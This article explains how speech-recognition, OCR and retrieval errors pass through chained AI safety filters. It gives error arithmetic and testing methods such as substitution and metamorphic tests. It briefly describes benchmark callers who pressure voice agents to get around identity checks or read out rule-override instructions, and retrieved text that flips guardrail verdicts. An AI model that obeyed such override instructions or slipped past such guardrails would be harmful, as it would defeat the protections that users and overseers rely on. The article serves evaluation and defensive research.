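# How speech recognition, text reading and retrieval errors change what AI safety filters catch

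## What is a chained safety filter, and how do errors pass through it?

Online platforms and AI developers use safety filters to find harmful material, such as threats, hate speech or requests for dangerous help, in what people post and in what they ask a language model. For many of these filters, another program first converts the material or adds to it, and the filter receives only the result. A filter that works this way is called a chained filter. Its classifier, the program that decides whether material is harmful, takes its input from the earlier program, called the upstream component. Any mistake in the upstream component's output becomes part of the classifier's input.

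Moderating voice messages in a chat app is a simple example. The *Audio Moderation* documentation from Stream, which sells chat and moderation software to app developers, describes the process. Stream accepts the recording at once so that the sender doesn't have to wait. In the background, speech recognition (the automatic conversion of speech to text) identifies the language and produces a transcript. A text classifier then checks the transcript for the categories of harm that the customer has switched on, such as hatred, and the system flags or blocks the message if a rule matches. Human moderators see flagged messages in a queue, with the recording and transcript attached. The classifier receives only the transcript, so music, background noise and other non-speech audio affect its result only if the recogniser turns them into recognisable words.

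*Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (Anaissi, Akram and colleagues, 2025) presents a chained filter for images. It detects hateful memes and extracts their captions by optical character recognition (OCR), the automatic reading of text in an image. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. A filter that checks the finished prompt therefore receives the user's question and all the added text.

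Vendors do not publish their designs, so it is hard to tell how common this arrangement is among commercial audio products. In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how the vendors' services handle requests and what they return, and inferred that most appear to transcribe the audio first and then moderate the text. Stream's documentation is consistent with this. One exception is Amazon's classifier, described in *Detecting toxic speech*, which uses tone and pitch as well as words but only supports recordings in US English.

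A guardrail is a separate classifier, often itself a language model, that labels a model's input or output safe or unsafe. In the voice agent software kit that OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* documents, guardrails check the transcript of the agent's own speech, by default after every 100 characters and once more at the end. Speaking a reply takes longer than generating its text, so the check can often stop a bad reply before the user hears it. The agent responds directly to the sound of the user's speech, while a separate model transcribes it, sometimes after the agent has begun to answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat that transcript as "a rough guide". A filter applied to it may therefore check a slightly different sentence from the one the agent responded to.

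### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most safety classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of harm. The filter flags items that score above a threshold and passes the rest. In a spam detector that Google uses as a teaching example, an email with a score of 0.75 goes to the spam folder or stays in the inbox depending on where the developer sets the threshold. Amazon's service similarly gives each stretch of speech between two natural pauses a score in each of seven categories, and lets the customer set the threshold.

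A filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, so a recall of 90% means a false negative rate of 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. With a lower threshold, the filter flags more harmful and harmless items, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Precision usually falls, and Google notes that attempts to improve either precision or recall often worsen the other.

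Recall depends only on how a filter treats harmful items, and the false positive rate only on how it treats harmless ones. Precision depends on both, so it also varies with prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Lecture slides from Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, describe the extreme case, in which a filter with its threshold at zero flags every item and its precision equals the prevalence. If one message in a hundred on a platform is harmful, that filter has perfect recall and a precision of 1%.

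Speech recognition has a measure of its own, the word error rate. To compute it, one aligns the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, which is a correct version that people have written or checked, or the script from which a computer synthesised the speech. One then counts the words that the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and divides by the number of words spoken. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, take the sentence "I was at home" and give one example of each type of error:

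- Substitution: "He was at home"
- Deletion: "I was home"
- Insertion: "I was not at home"

Each version has one error in four words, an error rate of 25%. The deletion leaves the meaning intact, but the insertion reverses it. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on a public leaderboard now average around 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

### Four routes to a wrong verdict

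The simplest failure in a chained filter occurs when the speech recogniser drops or replaces the word that made a message harmful. The classifier then receives a harmless text and correctly passes it. A study by Harrington and colleagues shows how common dropped and replaced words can be. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser, on about five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, and compared the output with a transcript that all three researchers had corrected in turn. Although the recordings were made in a quiet room with good microphones, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions accounted for 59% of the errors and deletions for 37%. In one place the system left out eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, which is long enough to contain an entire threat. The men were talking about hobbies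 and daily life, so the study does not measure how often harmful words disappear.

Many of the substitutions are also hard to notice from the transcript alone. In the same study, 88.5% of them changed the meaning, and just over a quarter changed it while still making sense in context and sounding like the original. A reader has little chance of spotting those without the audio. Stream's moderators could catch them by playing the recording, but only flagged recordings reach their queue. They may therefore correct a wrongly flagged message, but one that passed because the transcript missed its worst word is very unlikely to be corrected unless another user reports it. Stream also skips moderation entirely for audio files above 25 MB and files of unsupported types.

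Image filters lose words too. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers trained on memes with clean, ready-made captions. When the output of an OCR program replaced those captions, every classifier that used the text scored lower on the same images.

An upstream component can also introduce a harmful word that was not in the original. Harrington and colleagues mention "gum" transcribed as "gun". Insertions made up only about 4% of the errors in their data, but that figure understates the risk because substitutions like this one also introduce words that nobody said. Poor audio makes invented words more likely. Of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, CrisperWhisper supplied words for 57. Translation systems have the same problem. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which presents a translation model for speech and text, uses the term "added toxicity" for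 harmful language that appears in the output but not in the input. Its test counts a case only when the output is more toxic than the input.

The harm an invented word does depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues report, from vendors' technical documents, that commercial tools typically combine neural networks with fixed rules, and that Baidu's includes an extensive list of prohibited terms. Such a list flags a word regardless of context. Neural classifiers are more flexible, but they also rely on trigger words. In *DeToxy*, which introduced an early English dataset of toxic speech, Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) assembled a test set of harmless utterances that each contained at least one trigger word. All of their classifiers performed poorly on it, and the worst were chained ones whose text classifier was trained on written web comments. The trigger words in that test were really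 spoken, but a text classifier cannot distinguish them from words a recogniser has invented.

Even a perfect transcript can lack the evidence a filter needs, because it records the words but not the tone, emphasis or background sounds, and some kinds of abuse depend on those. *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin speech, notes that toxicity in speech is often implicit, and separates overtly toxic expressions from subtler cues in the way people speak. *Beyond Content* (2026) includes a benchmark subset in which only the delivery makes an utterance toxic, so even an error-free transcript doesn't help a text classifier detect it. A transcript can also make harmless speech look abusive, since a laugh may be all that distinguishes banter between friends from an insult, and transcripts normally leave laughs out. Memes pose a similar problem because their hatefulness often lies in the combination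 of picture and caption, and OCR extracts only the caption.

Better speech recognition does not solve this problem. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests for audio language models (language models that take sound directly as input), compared each model's transcription errors with its results on other tasks. Models that made fewer errors did better at translation, reading comprehension and other tasks where the answer lies in the words. On tasks that depend on how something was said, the trend was much weaker, and transcription quality made little difference on individual items. The tests measure general abilities, not safety, but the same pattern should hold for filters, so improving the recogniser should help them catch spoken slurs and threats far more than a menacing tone of voice.

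In the remaining route, an upstream component adds or alters text around the harmful part, which can shift the classifier's score even when no word is misread and no tone is lost. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, demonstrated this by attaching harmless Wikipedia passages to thousands of harmful questions. Since the questions stayed the same word for word, a reliable guardrail would have given each one the same label with and without the passages. Some of the labels changed, and more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They measured this with the flip rate, the share of items whose safety label changes when only the upstream processing or the context changes. The flip rate is easy to compute because it requires no correct labels, but it counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike.

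The threshold explains how harmless text can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, but 0.45 when surrounded by five encyclopaedia passages. That small drop reverses the verdict, while a question that had scored 0.95 would keep its label after the same drop. Smaller changes in transcripts could have a similar effect. For example, CrisperWhisper sometimes put a question mark in the middle of a sentence, an error that a word-by-word comparison can miss. This could move a borderline score in either direction, though Harrington and colleagues did not test that.

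### The arithmetic of a chain

The effect on recall follows from splitting the harmful items into those whose evidence survives the upstream step and those whose evidence does not:

> system recall = P(evidence survives) × recall if it survives + P(evidence lost) × recall if lost

Here P stands for the probability, or share, of harmful items. "Evidence survives" means that the classifier's input still contains what a careful reader would need in order to recognise the harm. The last factor is seldom zero, because the rest of a message can give it away even without its worst word. For harmless items the split is between those in which the upstream component has invented a harmful word and those in which it has not:

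> system false positive rate = P(harmful word invented) × flag rate if invented + P(none invented) × flag rate otherwise

In an invented example, a platform receives 100,000 voice clips, of which 1,000 are harmful. With perfect transcripts, its classifier would catch 90% of the harmful clips and flag 1% of the harmless ones. But transcription preserves the evidence of harm in only 95% of the harmful clips. The classifier catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest, so recall falls from 90% to 86.5% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865). The recogniser also inserts a harmful word into the transcripts of 0.5% of the harmless clips. The classifier flags 60% of those and 1% of the others, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.3% (0.005 × 0.60 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.01295).

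| Invented example | Perfect transcripts | Machine transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 865 |
| Harmful clips missed | 100 | 135 |
| Harmless clips flagged, of 99,000 | 990 | about 1,282 |
| Recall | 90% | 86.5% |
| False positive rate | 1% | about 1.3% |
| Precision | about 48% | about 40% |

These small changes in the two rates raise the number of harmful clips that get through by more than a third and lower precision by about seven percentage points. Precision drops because harmless clips outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging an extra 0.3% of the harmless clips adds nearly 300 false alarms. The problem gets worse as harmful clips become rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 clips were harmful, precision would fall from about 8% to about 6%, or one harmful clip in every sixteen that moderators opened. If half the clips were harmful, as in a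 balanced test set, precision would fall only from 98.9% to 98.5%, so a team that measured precision on such a set would learn almost nothing about its review queue.

Rearranging the recall formula shows that, compared with perfect transcripts, transcription errors lower the filter's recall by P(evidence lost) × (recall if it survives − recall if lost). In the example, that is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 percentage points. Even a classifier that caught every clip whose evidence survived, and still caught 20% of the others, would reach only 96% recall. Raising that limit requires a better upstream component or a second source of evidence, such as the sound itself.

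Discarded tone affects the formula in the same way as a lost word, by increasing the share of items without evidence. Text that only shifts the score leaves the survival rate unchanged but alters the classifier's performance on the evidence that survives. It can also change the flag rate on ordinary harmless items. If added text in the invented example lowered the catch rate on intact clips from 90% to 85%, system recall would fall to about 82%, even though the recogniser had made no further errors. A developer who responded to this fall by buying a better recogniser would be fixing the wrong component.

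The formula holds whether or not the two components tend to fail on the same items, provided that "recall if it survives" is measured on items whose evidence survived. Using separate test results for each component instead can give the wrong answer. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994) describes a speech translator whose four stages failed on 21.2%, 15.9%, 10.3% and 21.8% of their respective test items. Multiplying the success rates, which assumes that the failures are unrelated, predicts that 53.5% of utterances would go wrong somewhere. The actual figure was 46.2%, because an utterance that is difficult for one stage is often difficult for another, and an utterance that fails at two stages still produces only one wrong result.

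In a safety filter the mistake could go the other way. Harrington and colleagues list slang and emotional speech among the conditions in which recognisers do poorly, and abuse often involves both. Recognition errors might therefore remove the evidence mainly from crude, shouted clips that a text classifier would otherwise have caught easily. If so, error rates measured on calm speech would make the chain look better than it is. Recognition accuracy also varies with accent, age and ethnicity, so a single survival rate for a whole platform can hide a much lower rate for some users.

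A chained filter can still do better than a classifier that takes the sound directly. The example compares a chained filter with the same filter on perfect transcripts, which no platform has. *Seamless* (2023), a report on speech translation, includes a toxicity classifier called MuTox that accepts either text or speech. At a fixed precision, recall was more than 8% higher when a recogniser transcribed the speech first than when MuTox worked on the speech itself. A text classifier can be good enough on the correctly transcribed words to make up for those the recogniser gets wrong.

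### Why the average word error rate does not predict the damage

Word error rate, the figure that vendors and leaderboards publish, does not show how much a recogniser's errors damage a filter, because it counts all words equally. Suppose that each clip in the example has 50 words and that one of them decides the verdict. The 1,000 harmful clips then contain 50,000 words. Losing the decisive word in 5% of the clips means 50 wrong words, or 0.1% of the total, yet it lowers recall from 90% to 86.5%. A recogniser with a word error rate of 4.4% makes about 2,200 errors in the same clips. That rate is the same whether 50 of those errors fall on decisive words or 200 do, but with 200, a fifth of the clips would lose their evidence and recall would be 76%. Decisive errors are even rarer in the harmless clips, with 495 invented words in almost five million.

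Another weakness of published averages is that they come from general-purpose test sets, in which slurs and threats are presumably scarce. The averages also count differences that would not affect any filter's decision. Transcribing "gonna" as "going to" counts as an error, just as transcribing "gum" as "gun" does.

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested this experimentally on ordinary language tasks rather than safety ones. They synthesised speech from transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases, added echo and increasing levels of office noise, and transcribed the audio with Whisper. Then they repaired one class of words at a time, such as names or verbs, and gave each version to four language models. In the summarisation task, the worst recordings produced transcripts with a word error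 rate of about 90%. Repairing only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) reduced this to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarised these repaired transcripts much better than unrepaired ones with about the same error rate, in which content words were also wrong.

For summarising and answering questions, repairing names generally helped more for the effort than repairing verbs. That ranking may well not apply to safety, because whether a sentence is a threat can depend on its verb or on a "not". When Shapira and colleagues tested a task closer in form to moderation, labelling single utterances by their purpose, the ranking changed, and small function words became worth repairing. They also found that most models could summarise about as well as before until roughly a fifth of the words were wrong. A summary draws on a whole meeting, and other sentences will repeat most of what a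 garbled one contained. If a voice message contains only one slur and that word is transcribed wrongly, the rest of the message won't repeat it.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, reached the same explanation from safety data. They asked language models to score the safety of spoken dialogues with a single unsafe turn, and word error rates of only a few per cent noticeably shifted some models' scores. They suggest that only a few words matter for safety, so a small transcription error can erase the evidence for a low score. The larger version of Whisper made fewer errors on average but did not consistently give better results than the smaller one. Some models did worse with machine transcripts and others did better, so a change of recogniser that helps one classifier may harm another. Ivry and Watanabe recommend testing a filter on transcripts from the recogniser it will be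 used with, rather than assuming that the recogniser with the lower word error rate is safer.

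## How can a test show which component caused an error?

The most direct way to find out what transcription costs a filter is to run the same classifier twice on each recording, once with a correct transcript and once with the machine's. Such a comparison is a substitution test, and it takes four steps:

1. Collect recordings that have a known safety label and a reference transcript.
2. Run the classifier on the reference transcripts and note each verdict.
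3. Transcribe the recordings with the recogniser that the platform uses, and run the classifier on those transcripts without changing its threshold or instructions.
4. Compare the two verdicts for each recording.

If the classifier flags a threat in the reference transcript but passes the machine transcript, transcription caused the miss. If it misses the threat in both, perfect transcription would not have helped, because either the classifier failed or the evidence of the threat is not in any transcript. Ivry and Watanabe used this design to compare safety scores for original scripts with those for Whisper's transcripts.

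The comparison has to be made recording by recording because verdicts change in both directions. *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken factual questions in Telugu, shows this outside safety. When machine transcripts replaced correct ones, a language model's answers got worse on 11.9% of the questions and better on 4.8%. Totals would show only the net change of about 7%, although the transcripts affected nearly 17% of the questions. In one case that got worse, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the model's answer changed from "fungus", which was correct, to "heat".

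It is unclear how far a result for one recogniser and one classifier applies to others. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that recognition errors reduced the performance of strong and weak language models by about the same proportion. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss comes mostly from information that the recogniser destroyed, which no later component can restore. Ivry and Watanabe's mixed results on safety suggest instead that the effect varies between models. One possible reason is that a garbled question lacks information that any model would need to answer it, whereas a safety score also depends on how each model reacts to odd or broken text.

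A substitution test also cannot detect the loss of evidence that is missing from both transcripts, such as a threatening tone. Detecting that loss requires a third run with a model that receives the audio, but such a model usually differs from the text classifier in many other ways. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a speech model with a chain built on the same underlying language model. On a news-sorting task, when both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, for instance by filing stories about technology companies under business. Those errors came from the language model rather than the audio. On a task of classifying texts as positive or negative, however, 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript.

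An outside tester cannot always tell which part of a speech recogniser failed. Commercial services run their own speech detection before recognition. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which classifies the errors of dictation systems, points out that a missing word may have been lost in detection or in the recognition model, and the customer sees the same gap either way. Some audio never reaches the service because the app fails to send it.

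### Counting changed verdicts

A tester without correct safety labels can still compute the flip rate, the number of items whose label changed divided by the number of all items. With correct labels, the flips divide into negative ones, where the verdict goes from right to wrong, and positive ones, where it goes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy follows from the mix:

> change in accuracy = flip rate × (1 − 2 × share of flips that are negative)

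Accuracy stays the same if as many verdicts flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right, however many flip. For example, suppose a guardrail checks 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, first alone and then with retrieved text attached. The added text causes it to pass 25 harmful and 25 harmless messages that it had flagged before, and its other verdicts stay the same.

| Invented example | Message alone | With added text |
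|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 5% |

The flip rate is 25% (50 of 200), and the guardrail now misses more than half of the harmful messages. Accuracy is still the same in both columns because the 25 new misses and the 25 corrected false alarms cancel out. A tester therefore needs to count flips separately for harmful and harmless items.

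The formula depends only on items that flipped, so labelling a sample of those is enough to learn whether a change did more harm than good. She and colleagues did this for guardrails that check a language model's answers. They had more than 54,000 unlabelled answers and judged 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. Thirty flips is a small sample for comparing guardrails. If two-thirds of them are negative, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

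A tester can attribute a flipped verdict to one component only if everything else stays the same. Retrieved documents change both the chatbot's answer and the guardrail's input, so comparing verdicts on two separately generated answers would mix the two effects. She et al. generated each answer once and showed it to the guardrail with and without the documents. They also set the guardrails' temperature, which controls how much chance enters a language model's output, to zero. If a system does not allow this, the tester should first run identical inputs twice, because some labels will flip by chance.

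### Changes that should make no difference

Metamorphic testing uses the same idea on systems whose workings the tester cannot see. The tester changes an input in a way that should not change its correct label, then counts how often the system's label changes anyway. The rule connecting the two inputs is called a metamorphic relation. One example is that background traffic noise does not make an audible threat harmless. The experiment by She and colleagues also fits this description, with the relation that encyclopaedia passages do not make a dangerous question safe. The method suits problems where nobody knows the right output in advance, because it only checks whether two outputs agree.

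The method's results are only as good as the relation. If a change makes speech unintelligible, a filter that stops flagging it has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues, who applied the method to audio moderation, required that an altered recording keep its meaning and resemble what real users post, and that the relation be precisely defined. They also had people check that the altered clips were still toxic. They cite an earlier study of automatically generated tests for language software in which 44% of the test cases were false alarms, often because the alteration had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

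Because Wang and colleagues started from toxic recordings, their tests could reveal new misses but not new false alarms. A filter that flagged every clip would have passed every test, so a full test also needs a matching set of harmless recordings. A failed case also does not show whether the recogniser misheard the altered clip or the classifier misjudged a good transcript. If the service returns its transcript, the tester can at least check whether it still contains the harmful words.

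### Testing the whole system

Some failures arise only in a live conversation, such as when a voice agent cuts a caller off before the important word. End-to-end tests catch these failures by giving the complete system a realistic task and scoring the outcome. Systems built from several AI components seem to need such tests. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents in deployed systems into 23 failure modes and concluded that these systems fail in ways their individual components do not.

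*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan et al., 2026) tested eleven voice agents acting as a bank's card-services representative. For each call, the benchmark fills a database with customer records and gives a simulated caller a private goal. The caller speaks to the agent, which can look up customers and freeze, cancel or replace cards. A language model then checks the conversation and the log of the agent's actions against a fixed list of requirements, all of which the agent must meet. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the caller applies pressure, for instance to get around the identity check. Each agent ran every scenario three times, for a total of 3,300 calls.

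A misheard card number, a badly timed interruption and a dropped connection all count against the agent if they spoil the call, as they would for a real customer. The agents completed between 43% and 71% of their calls. The 57 calls in which the recording contained no words from the caller, mostly because the call never connected, also counted as failures. Counting all these problems is reasonable when measuring service, but it makes the score an unreliable measure of safety. In one scenario, the caller reads out instructions meant to override the agent's rules. The agents met the safety requirement in all 32 calls that the grader could assess, but they scored 32 out of 33 because a call with nothing to grade counted as a failure.

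An end-to-end test cannot show which component caused an error if several are swapped at once. Meyer and colleagues replaced one agent's recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser with models from NVIDIA, and completion fell from 71% to 43%. In 33 of the 300 calls, the new synthesiser failed at start-up and the agent never greeted the caller. Among answered calls the gap was still 22.7 percentage points, and any of the three models could account for it. They propose changing one component at a time in future work. Their grader is also a source of error, because it is a single language model that they did not check against human verdicts.

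Reading failed conversations can show more specifically which component caused an error. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the same customer-service tasks by text and by voice. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three commercial voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio, which included noise, varied accents and interruptions. The text and voice systems ran on different models, so speech alone may not explain the gap. Two raters therefore marked the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations. Of these, 43 were on tasks that text models had completed but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. The agent's transcription errors caused 10 of those failures and its reasoning errors caused 13. The other 48 were on tasks that became too hard only with realistic audio, and transcription and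 reasoning errors caused 16 each. Errors by the simulated customer caused 14 of the 91 failures.

Marking the first error introduces its own bias toward blaming the component that acted earliest, even if a later one could have recovered by asking the customer to repeat a name. Mistakes by the simulated customer are easier to deal with. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of complete voice agents, detects them automatically and reruns the conversation before scoring it.

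In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) found that only 13 of the 91 evaluations they reviewed used a database or a log of the agent's actions to check what it had done. They argue that outcome scores can show that a system failed, but finding where it failed requires evidence from its components. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends collecting that evidence by testing each component alone, including the safety classifiers, before testing the whole chain. Testers can then see when one component gets worse, even if the overall score is still good.

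### Synthetic speech and repeated dialogues

Synthesised speech is convenient for all of these tests because nobody has to record abuse or transcribe it by hand, but it is often easier to recognise than real speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one recogniser had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. A substitution test on the synthetic clips would make it look as if transcription caused almost no errors in the filter.

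Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and calculated how many real recordings, drawn at random, would give an equally good estimate of a recogniser's error rate. The copies made by one widely used speech generator with a stock voice were as informative as about 9 real recordings. The best copies, which imitated each speaker's voice and the sound of the original recording, matched between 70 and 122. Imitating the voices and recording sound in the same way made another generator's speech harder to recognise than the originals, so a tester cannot assume that error rates measured on synthetic speech are too low and raise them to compensate.

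Rare words also make errors harder to trace, which matters for filters because some slurs and drug names are rare. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that on human recordings of read English, recognition missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. If a synthesised slur is missing from a transcript, the recogniser may have misheard it or the synthesiser may have mispronounced it. To check whether synthesis affected their results, Ivry and Watanabe resynthesised harmless turns and scored the dialogues again. Safety scores rose by only 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the original dialogues were also synthetic, so the check does not show how much the scores would differ on real speech.

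Their benchmark also illustrates a statistical trap. It contains 24,000 unsafe dialogues, but Ivry and Watanabe made all of them from 100 originals by replacing one turn at a time, about 240 variants each. Variants of one dialogue share most of their words and voices, so a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others. For groups of equal size, a standard formula converts such a sample into the number of independent items that would be equally informative:

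> effective sample size = items / (1 + (items per group − 1) × correlation within a group)

If the correlation were only 0.1, the 24,000 dialogues would be worth about 960 independent ones, and the true margin of error would be five times as wide as one calculated without accounting for the grouping. Ivry and Watanabe avoided this mistake by drawing 100 original dialogues at random, with repeats allowed, and taking all the variants of each. They recalculated the result and did this 1,000 times to see how much the result varied. They also kept all variants of a dialogue together when choosing the best instructions for a model, so that they never tested the instructions on near-copies of the dialogues used to choose them.

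### Thresholds and the order of repairs

A substitution test with a fixed threshold measures the loss a platform would see if it changed nothing else, and part of that loss may be easy to recover. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful clips and flags 1% of harmless ones on clean text. On machine transcripts all its scores drop a little, so it catches 80% and flags 0.5%. Lowering the threshold until it again flags 1% of harmless clips raises recall to 86%. Transcription then accounts for four of the ten percentage points lost, and the other six came from using a threshold set for different text. Testers can separate the two by reporting results at both thresholds, provided they choose the new one on recordings outside the test set.

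When two components both need improvement, the credit each receives can depend on which one the tester repairs first. Here is an invented example, with the number of harmful clips caught out of 100:

| Invented example | Machine transcripts | Perfect transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 60 | 70 |
| Improved classifier | 65 | 90 |

Perfecting the transcripts first adds 10 clips, and the better classifier then adds 20. In the opposite order, the classifier adds 5 and the transcripts add 25. Both orders raise the total from 60 to 90, but the gain credited to the transcripts depends on which component is improved first. The better classifier's gains come mostly from details that machine transcripts lose, so each improvement adds few clips without the other.

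Banks face the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes a solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order of changing the inputs. In the example, this attributes 17.5 clips to the transcripts and 12.5 to the classifier. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the method to whole components by replacing actual values with each model's estimates, much as a substitution test replaces a reference transcript with a machine's. The method requires a run for every combination of repairs, so two components need four runs, three need eight, and four need sixteen. The average also hides the most practical fact in the example, that a team should make both improvements because either one alone would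 probably help little.

Real systems show this interaction to varying degrees. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a program that captions photographs using three components. The first lists what is in the picture, the second writes candidate captions, and the last picks the best. They paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the program, and had other people rate the resulting captions. Without corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the list raised this to 68.0%, only the candidate captions to 59.3%, and only the final choice to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%, a total gain close to the sum of the separate gains. The last component mattered most, although the designers had expected the first to.

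Individual captions sometimes got worse after a repair. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the program had wrongly listed a computer. When the computer was removed from the list, the caption mentioned a person instead of a bear, because the caption-writing component rated a bear in glasses as very unlikely. Similarly, if a filter's classifier had learned to recognise a slur from the recogniser's usual misspelling of it, a better recogniser could make the filter miss the slur by spelling it correctly.

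Ray and colleagues added difficulties one at a time and found that the separate effects did not always add up to the combined effect. On retail tasks, noise, accents and interruptions individually changed the completion rate of xAI's agent by −2, −18 and +4 percentage points, a total of −16. All three together lowered it by only 10 points. With 114 tasks, the four-point gain amounts to four or five conversations and may be chance, but the example is a reason to be wary of adding up separately measured effects.

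### What an average leaves out

In the same experiment, the average hid large differences between agents. Accents lowered completion by 10 points on average across the three agents, but by 18 for xAI's and 1 for Google's. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices for the accents and treat the exact figures as indicative. Averages over types of harm can also mislead. Ivry and Watanabe found models that did well overall but barely separated safe from unsafe dialogues in some categories.

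Figures that AI developers publish for whole systems need the same care. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that hand some requests over to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. This figure covers harmful and harmless sessions together, so it isn't a false positive rate, but it does limit how high that rate could be. If 99% of sessions were harmless and every handover was a mistake, the classifiers would have interrupted at most just over 5% of the harmless sessions. The figure doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

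The burden also varies by subject. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests, a far larger effect than the session figure suggests. On another benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on those where the safeguards handed the response to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect harder questions rather than the change of model. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and according to its documentation, the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses while the company works on their false positive rate.

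## How many harmful remarks does a filter miss because speech was misheard?

The most detailed evidence comes from Ivry and Watanabe's spoken-dialogue benchmark. Their results show that transcription can greatly weaken a model's response to unsafe speech even when the recogniser gets about 95% of the words right. The effect varies too much between models to summarise in a single figure, and the results do not include a count of missed remarks.

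### The test conversations

The 100 original conversations were harmless chats about subjects such as cars, cooking and pets, each three to ten turns long. They come from DeepDialogue, a collection of English dialogues written by language models and voiced by a speech synthesiser. For every turn, GPT-4o wrote 40 unsafe replacements, one for each combination of eight categories of harm and five levels of severity. The categories are hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, dangerous activities, deception and a general "overall" category. With about six turns per conversation, this gives the 24,000 unsafe versions. A synthesiser produced each replacement in an imitation of the original speaker's voice. The rest of the conversation stayed the same, so any consistent difference in a model's scores comes from the replaced turn.

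Level 1, the lowest on the severity scale, is a hint of negativity or unease, described in the instructions to GPT-4o as "barely noticeable". Level 3 includes implicit threats, and level 5 is explicit violence or something equally serious. Five people who listened to and read a sample of 160 conversations marked 90% of the level 1 versions as unsafe and every version at level 3 or above. They also marked 15% of the harmless conversations as unsafe, perhaps because they knew they were looking for safety problems. The 90% figure may therefore overestimate how noticeable the mildest remarks are.

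Seven language models then scored the conversations from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (completely safe). One, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reads only text. The other six are audio language models, which received the transcript, the sound or both. For the transcripts, Ivry and Watanabe ran a substitution test with the original scripts as the reference and two sizes of Whisper, Large and Base, as the recognisers.

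### Recognition errors on unsafe speech

Whisper's word error rate was higher on the unsafe turns than on the safe ones, by about a third for Whisper Large and by three-quarters for Whisper Base.

| Word error rate | Whisper Large | Whisper Base |
|---|---|---|
| Safe turns | 1.45% | 3.01% |
| All unsafe turns | 1.95% | 5.27% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
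| General category | 3.05% | 7.58% |

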